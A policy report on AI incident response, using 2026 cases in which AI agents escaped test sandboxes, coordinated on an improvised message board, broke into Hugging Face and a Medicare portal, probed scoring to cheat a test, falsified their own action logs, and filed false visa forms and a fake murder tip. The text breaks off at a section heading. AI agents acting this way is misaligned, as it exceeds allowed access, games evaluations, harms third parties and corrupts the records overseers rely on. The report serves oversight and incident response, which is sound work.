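An executive order is a weak foundation, and people said so early on. The Department of Homeland Security, which housed the board, drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to put it into law. In July 2024, after a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed his own bill so that "no future presidential administration could abolish it". Neither bill became law in time.

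On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The stated aim was to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. The order covered every committee, so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to silence this board in particular. But it left unfinished the board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies.

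The board picked its own cases and ran no hotline, so a drop in reports could not show lost trust. It needed companies to talk to it candidly and voluntarily. Nobody has measured whether companies became warier of federal reviewers after January 2025, though they had reason to wonder who would end up with their files.

By autumn 2026 Congress was trying to rebuild something similar with AI added. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, to create a five-member board. The president would appoint members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and investigate near-misses, but it would not assign legal fault. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure,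 which might leave out a case like Hugging Face.

A bipartisan proposal for a cyber and AI review board followed. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported it on 18 November, during a run of technology outages. According to Nextgov/FCW, security officials told Congress that the outages came from routine maintenance and patching, not malicious activity. Their explanation may well have been right, but someone outside the agencies concerned should be able to check it.

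### Rules for an AI centre and what they would cost

The Tor case suggests a written ban on secondary use, which reporters can read before they send anything. Because a promise does not override a subpoena, the centre would also need either a law that shields its reports, which overlaps with safe harbour for reporters, or a fixed schedule for deleting records. The law would sometimes protect a company that deserved prosecution, and deletion would prevent analysts from using old logs to recognise the same agent a year later. The ban should also cover the host's other research, because a host that attacks live systems under a defence contract will struggle to collect confidential reports. Keeping such work separate from the centre means turning down money and probably losing some good researchers who want to do it.

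The centre should warn everyone at the same time, except that those who can help fix the problem or who face unusual danger may be warned earlier. Nobody should be able to pay for early warning, although this rules out a source of income that CERT/CC found useful. Litchfield complained that NGSS did not know who was getting its findings, so the centre should also show each reporter the list of early recipients. Having to justify each name on the list would slow staff down in an emergency, while an AI agent was still loose. A reasonable compromise is to send the warning first and show the reporter the list within a day.

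China's rule suggests a tougher restriction, that intelligence agencies should not receive the details of an unfixed weakness unless they need them to stop the incident. The centre should record every such transfer. This restriction matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a jailbreak may stay useful to an attacker long after a vendor would have patched a software flaw. However, intelligence agencies often know the most about foreign hackers, and they may respond by sharing less with the centre. An international centre would face an even more awkward choice if the law required one member to give its government whatever it learned. The centre would have to withhold details from that member or accept that every report might reach that government.

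The usual remedy for political dismissal is a statute with fixed terms, as in Markey's bill. Such a statute would have made it harder to dismiss the whole 2022 board in a day, provided that it also stopped a president from removing members early. A simpler precaution is to publish interim findings and name in advance another body to take over open cases, so that the work is not lost if the staff are dismissed. A permanent board also has drawbacks. Senate confirmation can take months, a protected board is hard to replace if it performs badly, and Congress would have to amend the law whenever AI incidents no longer fit its definitions.

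## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were handled

When AI agents broke into other people's systems in 2026, the developers mostly decided whom to tell and when. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly required developers to report the incidents, and that no incident had clearly met the definitions in state laws. The year is therefore a reasonable test of how voluntary reporting works without a centre to report to.

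Four groups of incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct. Developers supplied most of the evidence, which omits anything that neither they nor the victims noticed.

### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards. Others ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

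OpenAI had already had several warnings. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and saw one using a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's internal software store. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the same board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator control of the store on 26 June and kept it until the store crashed on 4 July.

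The crash finally exposed the break-in. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the holes it knew about and reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

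They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also misused a customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI has not named, and a third party's application hosted with the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reported that Hugging Face had warned of exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

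OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already published its warning. The alert was about agents in later test runs breaking further into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Responders stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the link might have taken much longer to find.

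### What the two investigations concluded

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful for the group. Agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

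METR believed the agents broke into another company mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had got them legitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the break-in.

Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That is a modest share, but incident investigators have to start from those records.

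OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. Its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour in training. The research agents that rebuilt the board in July had been trained while the earlier board was in use.

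OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may be true, but METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it respond well. The people who investigated the 27 June alert correctly linked it to the test but let the test continue.

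Neither report explains why they did so, which is probably the most important question left open. METR's remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. No outsider has therefore publicly examined the decision to carry on in June or to restart in July, and in August OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures. The EU's AI Office has since opened an investigation, after judging that the information OpenAI had given it was insufficient.

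It is also unclear what ended the attack. Activity dropped after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why they stopped. Its data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communications, and the investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also say that, while drafting the report, they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions. The figures are best treated as good estimates.

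### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and testing. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

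Nobody noticed the Medicare case at the time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written up the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for flaw reports from the public. Agency staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.

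The warning then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on 24 September.

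The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The agent left a small test file on the server.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. The company said it had delayed because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

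The choice of inbox is easier to defend than the delay, because Services Australia had set up that address for people reporting security flaws. An outsider who had only found a flaw would have been right to use it, but OpenAI should have telephoned, because its own system had already used the flaw to get in.

### Gemini in three companies' systems

In May the security company Irregular tested Google's Gemini model by asking it to attack a fictional company. The fictional name accidentally overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

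Google confirmed this on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Google said that Gemini had stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and that there had been no damage. Google also said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Irregular blamed human error and said it had fixed the known problems.

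That explanation is plausible for a model told to attack a target and given the wrong address. The two companies' handling of the aftermath is harder to assess, because neither has publicly said when it noticed or when the victims found out. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The test took place in May, so their count presumably starts in late July, but they do not explain what happened then. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that by September, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

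### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Two incidents at Anthropic involved no break-in at all. Its models filled in official forms on real websites and submitted them.

One model applied for US visas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application on the State Department's website in May and 19 in August, none of which had been processed when reviewers found them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the forms were incomplete and that the agents used the real site after practice versions failed to load.

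The other agent submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The test had sent it to randomly selected websites, including one that collects information on such cases. It had no information about the murder, but it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Citing other outlets, Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and says it does not seem to have diverted police resources.

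Both cases became public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases the company had found as having "minimal real-world impact" and being much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police issued their own statement that day. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has since switched off some live web access in its tests and added oversight.

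"Minimal" seems right for 20 unprocessed forms. The tip could have been worse, because a murder investigation may have few leads and a detective has no reason to suspect that a plausible lead came from a software test.

### Detection delays and notification delays

The time a developer takes to notice an incident is easily confused with the time it then takes to tell those affected.

| Incident | Occurrence | Detection by developer | Notice to those affected | Publication | Detection delay | Notification delay |
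|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days | Under a day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Gemini | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visa applications | May and August, days unknown | Unknown | Early October | 9 October | Unknown | Unknown |
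| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Unknown, reportedly after 18 September | Early October | 9 October | Over two months | About three weeks at most |

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. If Mitchell's sources are right, Anthropic did not know about the tip during that time. That would be a serious failure of monitoring, and a rule about prompt reporting would not have helped.

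OpenAI's two cases are more informative because they involve the same company and are only weeks apart. OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. In July, Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police, and the agents were still active in OpenAI's own systems. In August, nobody outside the company was asking about the incident. Most likely, OpenAI moved faster in July because it was under pressure, though it also had far more old records to sort through in August.

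### What a response centre could have changed

A centre does not see a developer's logs, so it can do little to shorten the first delay, but it can try to shorten the second. It can also combine facts held by different organisations, which would have mattered most in July.

When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, they learned that Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's software-store server and the outside storage account the agents had been using. If Hugging Face had passed those details to a centre on 16 July, the centre could have sent them to the few developers capable of building such agents and asked whether anyone recognised them. OpenAI would probably have recognised its own server at once. That would have saved up to four days, assuming Hugging Face already had the details on 16 July and was willing to share them.

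Those four days would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July. They might have let OpenAI stop its agents from reading 956 stored secrets in its cloud systems on 19 July, including credentials for its security tools.

To protect Hugging Face, a centre would have needed to hear about the earlier break-in when OpenAI's staff found it on 5 July, and persuade OpenAI not to restart two days later. It is much less certain that a centre could have done this, because OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, and outsiders with less information could easily have agreed. OpenAI promptly reported the software flaw to JFrog, as CERT/CC would advise, but there was no comparable place to report that a group of agents had found the flaw, shared it and kept control of a server for over a week. A specialist at a centre who heard about the agents might have asked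 whether fixing one flaw would stop them.

A centre could have saved the most time in the Medicare case. Services Australia was still able to confirm the flaw on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had written it up. Another attacker could have found it in that time, so the notification delay was risky even though the agent did little damage. A centre with a direct line to Australia's cyber agencies could have passed on a warning the same day and vouched for OpenAI's message so that it did not wait in an inbox among other messages. It could also have shortened the 12 days Services Australia took to ask OpenAI for details.

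All of this depends on OpenAI contacting the centre in August, when its policy was to finish investigating before reporting. A careful company would have good reason to wait unless the centre accepted incomplete reports and promised not to treat early mistakes in them as deception.

Because dates are missing for the Gemini incident, we can only guess how much time a centre would have saved. But it could also have warned other developers, much as CERT/CC alerts companies downstream of a flawed product. The error was in Irregular's test, so any other developer whose models went through the same test was exposed to the same risk. To warn them, the centre would have needed to hear from Irregular or Google before September.

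A centre could have done little about the visa forms, because the State Department had received only a few incomplete applications among many real ones and had no reason to call anybody. A centre could also have done little for the Philadelphia police, who would have heard roughly three weeks earlier at best. In both cases, Anthropic needed to read its own test records sooner, ideally before the number of applications grew from one in May to 20 by the end of August.

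A centre might still have prompted Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its own. After a serious incident, a centre could ask every developer to run the same search and tell them what to look for. If Anthropic had searched in late July for agents acting on live websites, it might have found the May visa form and the Philadelphia tip before its models filed the other 19 applications.

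## Bodies given an AI incident role, 2024 to 2026

When the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several organisations could already claim a role in handling AI incidents, and governments have created more since. Most collect information, and far fewer could help someone while an agent is in their systems.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the agency's May workshop, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice, typically from a company to an authority, that a serious event has happened. Incident response means containing the incident and recovering from it in real time. The slides advise against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

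### CISA and the two AI-ISACs

In January 2025, after two exercises in 2024, CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and foreign agencies. The playbook explains what a company should include when it volunteers information about an incident or vulnerability in an AI system. CISA can then compare the report with others, warn other organisations or coordinate a response.

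This would have suited Hugging Face in July, but it would have suited OpenAI less well on 5 July. Anyone following a cybersecurity playbook would probably have treated the break-in on its server as a software flaw and reported it to JFrog, as OpenAI did. CISA rarely discusses individual reports in public, so it is hard to judge how well the playbook has worked in practice.

The agency's main reporting form has the same slant. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the form now collects more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. This detail suits a report of a break-in but is little help to someone reporting an agent that filled in a visa application. A rule that would make cyber incident reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House review in November 2026,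 although a CISA official had hoped in February for an announcement within weeks.

CISA also has fewer people to read the reports it receives. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute often critical of the administration, the government cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

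In July 2025 the federal AI Action Plan ordered an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the AI safety institute and the White House cyber director's office were assigned the work. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector such as water or banking. AI companies would probably exchange threat information there and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

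In February 2026 this AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to CISA's Nick Andersen. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were weighing several ways to divide its leadership between government and industry, and that Andersen knew of no launch date. The centre does not seem to have opened since, so it has no record of handling real incidents.

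A private body took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It is separate from the AI-ISAC that the White House ordered, so a company that says it has told "the AI-ISAC" about an incident may not have told the government. In February 2026, about four months after the private body took the name, Andersen said officials wanted to get their version right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

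Developers also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members exchange information about threats to their models, dangerous capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The forum could be useful for asking several developers whether they recognise an intruder's server, but Hugging Face or Services Australia would first have to know that it existed and then persuade a member to raise the question.

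### Gold Eagle

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is further along than the AI-ISAC. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House presented it the following month. The Treasury runs it, with help from CISA, the Defense Department, infrastructure operators and suppliers of open-source software. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (15 July 2026), which apparently describes the same arrangement, reported that developers of open-source AI models were also taking part. One aim was to stop companies duplicating each other's work.

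Gold Eagle takes in vulnerabilities, mainly those that people find with AI tools, and is meant to produce patches, the most urgent first. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that outsiders submit flaws through a platform developed with the SEI, which hosts CERT/CC. The article abbreviates the platform's name to "VINTS", but the full name it gives, Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, belongs to VINCE, the case platform that CERT/CC already used. Gold Eagle has therefore probably borrowed or extended CERT/CC's system. That would be sensible, but two bodies that answer to different authorities may then depend on the same small pool of analysts.

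The White House said Gold Eagle was already collecting reports and setting priorities for patching, which is more than the AI-ISAC can claim. However, the officials CyberScoop quoted gave no example of a flaw that was fixed sooner as a result. Gold Eagle would have been a reasonable place to report the flaw in JFrog's software, but it has no obvious use for a report about how the agents behaved.

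Michael Daniel, who was White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told CyberScoop that AI-assisted phishing might turn out to be just phishing, or might be fundamentally different. Gold Eagle relies on the first possibility being true. That seems reasonable for software flaws, because a patch works the same way whoever found the flaw. The July agents are better evidence that AI does make a fundamental difference.

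### The Super Intelligence Force and Emil Michael's reporting system

In the summer of 2026 the White House was also drafting a framework with AI companies. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials presented the final version in early August without letting anyone scan or photograph it, so companies were working from memory. That version contained no process for public incident reporting.

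The White House published its next attempt on 29 September, an executive order together with an accord on "super intelligence" that the heads of AI companies signed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

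A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

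The Force's first case came within days. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the visa applications from Anthropic's test model prompted its first "action". This was a statement that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, and that the Force would not tolerate "delayed notification".

This came too late to help with the visa applications, since Anthropic had already told the government about them. The Force used the case to warn everyone else, which may have been worthwhile, but it did not have to take a report, analyse anything or stop an agent.

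The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three subjects as "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

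At the same meeting, Michael was assigned to build a reporting system for developers. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This is a much broader range than the control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in guidance published the next day.

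A month later the system was still unfinished. In mid-November, Michael described his work with developers on reporting protocols as ongoing, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website. The Force also recommended some temporary protection for companies that report in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026).

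Michael's system could receive many reports. Johnson reported that many researchers at the developers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. If there were a thousand escapes and a tenth of them produced a report, someone would have to sort a hundred reports and work out which described an agent that was still loose. The published plans cover how warnings reach the government, but give much less detail on who will read them at night or call the victim.

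Developers will also consider who receives their reports. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael was ready to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. CERT/CC has never been able to threaten vendors with anything similar. The threat may lead companies to report more, but it may also lead them to have lawyers word the reports carefully. The chair runs the intelligence community and Michael works for the military, so the system would put information about unfixed weaknesses close to the agencies most likely to want it for other purposes. A written limit on secondary use would therefore matter more here than at CISA.

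### A safety institute with three names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 to test models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. These contacts may be the institute's best asset in an emergency. If a model started giving out instructions for a pathogen, people in the taskforce could judge whether the instructions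 would work. But the taskforce exists for research and testing, and its founding announcement includes no requirement that members be reachable outside working hours.

In October 2026 the institute also became a place to send reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the joint guidance creates channels for sharing control incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. NSA's part of the work belongs to another new office, the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Hoefer expects a growing body of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. This is a good argument for collecting reports, but it holds even if nobody reads them for a week, and an emergency service has to act sooner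 than that.

The guidance is also written from the operator's perspective. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The July case supports this criticism because Hugging Face could not have known which developer's reporting channel to use.

The institute's reporting line is in some doubt. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A direct line to the White House could speed up decisions in a crisis, but it could also make developers more reluctant to tell NIST's technical staff about embarrassing near-misses.

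It is also unclear who would coordinate these offices. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the National Security Council used to be a central point for technology issues that cut across agencies, but that the administration's executive order on AI security gives it no role.

The most detailed outside analysis of an AI incident so far came from METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Johnson reported that critics ask why developers rely on such small groups after incidents instead of hiring established response firms. An ordinary response firm would know more about networks and stolen credentials, but it would have had less practice in working out why 1,200 agents started cooperating. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (November 2025) concluded that the government lacked enough AI security specialists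 for a crisis and typically took months to hire.

### Britain, the European Union, Australia and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and studies their risks. It is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over logs or stop an agent. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes reports of cyber incidents and helps victims of the most serious ones. A British company in Hugging Face's position would call the NCSC, which could ask the institute to help identify the model. This arrangement is sensible for an intrusion, but a control incident without any hacking would be harder to assign, since the victim might be a police force that had received a false tip.

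The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Unlike the British institute, the Office can enforce its demands.

The Office is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and may eventually learn why staff let the tests continue in June. That would be valuable, but it is supervision after the event, and a European hospital with an AI agent in its network would still need help from its national CSIRT.

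Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 to monitor and test advanced AI and advise the government. The institute has no powers of its own over developers. The Medicare breach was the country's first well-documented test of handling an AI incident. The main problem was that OpenAI's warning took too long to reach the right people, which had little to do with understanding models. The institute's experts could have helped Services Australia question OpenAI about what the agent did, but to receive the warning sooner, Australia needed a phone number that OpenAI knew and would use.

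China assigns more of its AI incident response to its existing emergency system. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, handles cyber incidents and publishes warnings. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has issued emergency response guidance for generative AI services that sorts incidents by type and severity and advises companies on preparing for them. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also covers AI security. On paper, this is closer to an integrated system than anything the US government has, because AI incidents fit into a chain of command that already deals with other emergencies.

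It is harder to tell how well the system works, because no Chinese case has a public record comparable to OpenAI's or METR's reports on July. A plan that looks orderly may work badly when a local official has to decide whether to report bad news to superiors. Foreign developers would have another reason to hesitate to report incidents, since state hackers have received information reported under China's rules on software flaws. Developers might be willing to send CNCERT/CC the address of a server that their agent had attacked, but not an explanation of how the agent got in.

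### Who answers a call from abroad

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel would be most useful if, for example, an American developer's agents got into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. A message from Washington explaining that the agents had escaped from a test, and naming the servers they used, could prevent a dangerous mistake. It is not publicly clear which office would answer on either side, or what kind of incident would justify a call.

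A hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. Officials may refuse a call because talking would look weak, or because they do not yet know what they are allowed to admit.

The American end also depends on what developers have told their own government. Suppose the agents that entered Hugging Face in July had entered a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had called on 14 July. An American official could have asked every agency in Washington and truthfully denied any knowledge of the intrusion, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until 20 July. A confident denial that later proved false might have done more harm than no answer. The two governments would do better to agree on an interim reply, such as "we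 are checking with the developers", and a time for the next call.

Friendly countries have a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The members compare methods for testing models and run joint tests. In late 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes this work accurately and suggests little role in emergencies.

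The network could still help in a case like Medicare. CAISSI knows people at OpenAI and Australia's institute and could have introduced them within a day, though as a favour between colleagues. National CSIRTs already pass urgent warnings to each other across borders, so for an intrusion it would be simpler to use their contacts and bring in the institutes when someone needs to know how a model behaves.

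### Functions and gaps

The table compares these bodies and CERT/CC on the work an emergency centre would have to do. "None known" means no public plan or description gives the body that function.

| Body | Intake | Round-the-clock desk | Technical analysis | Containment help | Public advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities, including some in AI | None known for AI | Software, some AI | Patches and workarounds | Yes |
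| CISA | Cyber incidents; control incidents and near-misses | Yes, for cyber incidents | Software and networks | For some victims of cyber incidents | Yes, on cyber threats |
| Government AI-ISAC | Planned | None known | Planned, on threats | None known | Planned alerts to businesses |
| Gold Eagle | Vulnerabilities found with AI | None known | Software flaws | Patches | None known |
| Super Intelligence Force | Planned, from developers | None known | None known | None known | Warnings to developers |
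| CAISSI | Control incidents and near-misses | None known | Models | Written guidance | Written guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' flaws and threats | None known | By members | None known | Mostly shared among members |
| UK AI Security Institute | None known for incidents | None known | Models | None known | Research reports |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, by law | None known | Models | Through legal powers | None known |
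| Australia's institute | None known for incidents | None known | Models | None known | Advice and research |
| CNCERT/CC (China) | Cyber incidents | Yes, for cyber incidents | Software and networks | For cyber incidents | Yes, on cyber threats |
| US–China channel | Government to government | Unknown | None known | None known | None known |

Many bodies take incident reports, especially in Washington. A developer that finds an escaped agent could soon be required, or choose, to report it to CISA, NSA, CAISSI and Michael's system, and to send the software flaw to Gold Eagle or CERT/CC. Each recipient would have only part of the information. If a victim reports to CISA and the developer reports to the Pentagon, someone still has to match the two reports, which was the problem in July.

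Several bodies also claim a role in technical analysis, but experts on AI models and experts on networks mostly work in different places. Public advisories cover software well but offer little on agents. No body in the table regularly warns companies about, for example, which credentials escaped agents are collecting that week.

The desk and containment columns are the emptiest. CISA and CNCERT/CC can take an urgent call about a cyber incident, but none of these bodies is known to keep someone on duty who can recognise a control incident, reach the right person at each developer and ask a storage provider to cut off an agent's account. An engineer who discovered today what OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July would have more places to report it, but it would still be nobody's job outside the company to question a restart.

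## Proposed designs for a response centre

Several groups have designed a body that could serve as a response centre, most of them before the break-ins of July 2026. Many of the differences between their designs arise because the groups had different failures in mind.

### A rapid response team modelled on CERT/CC

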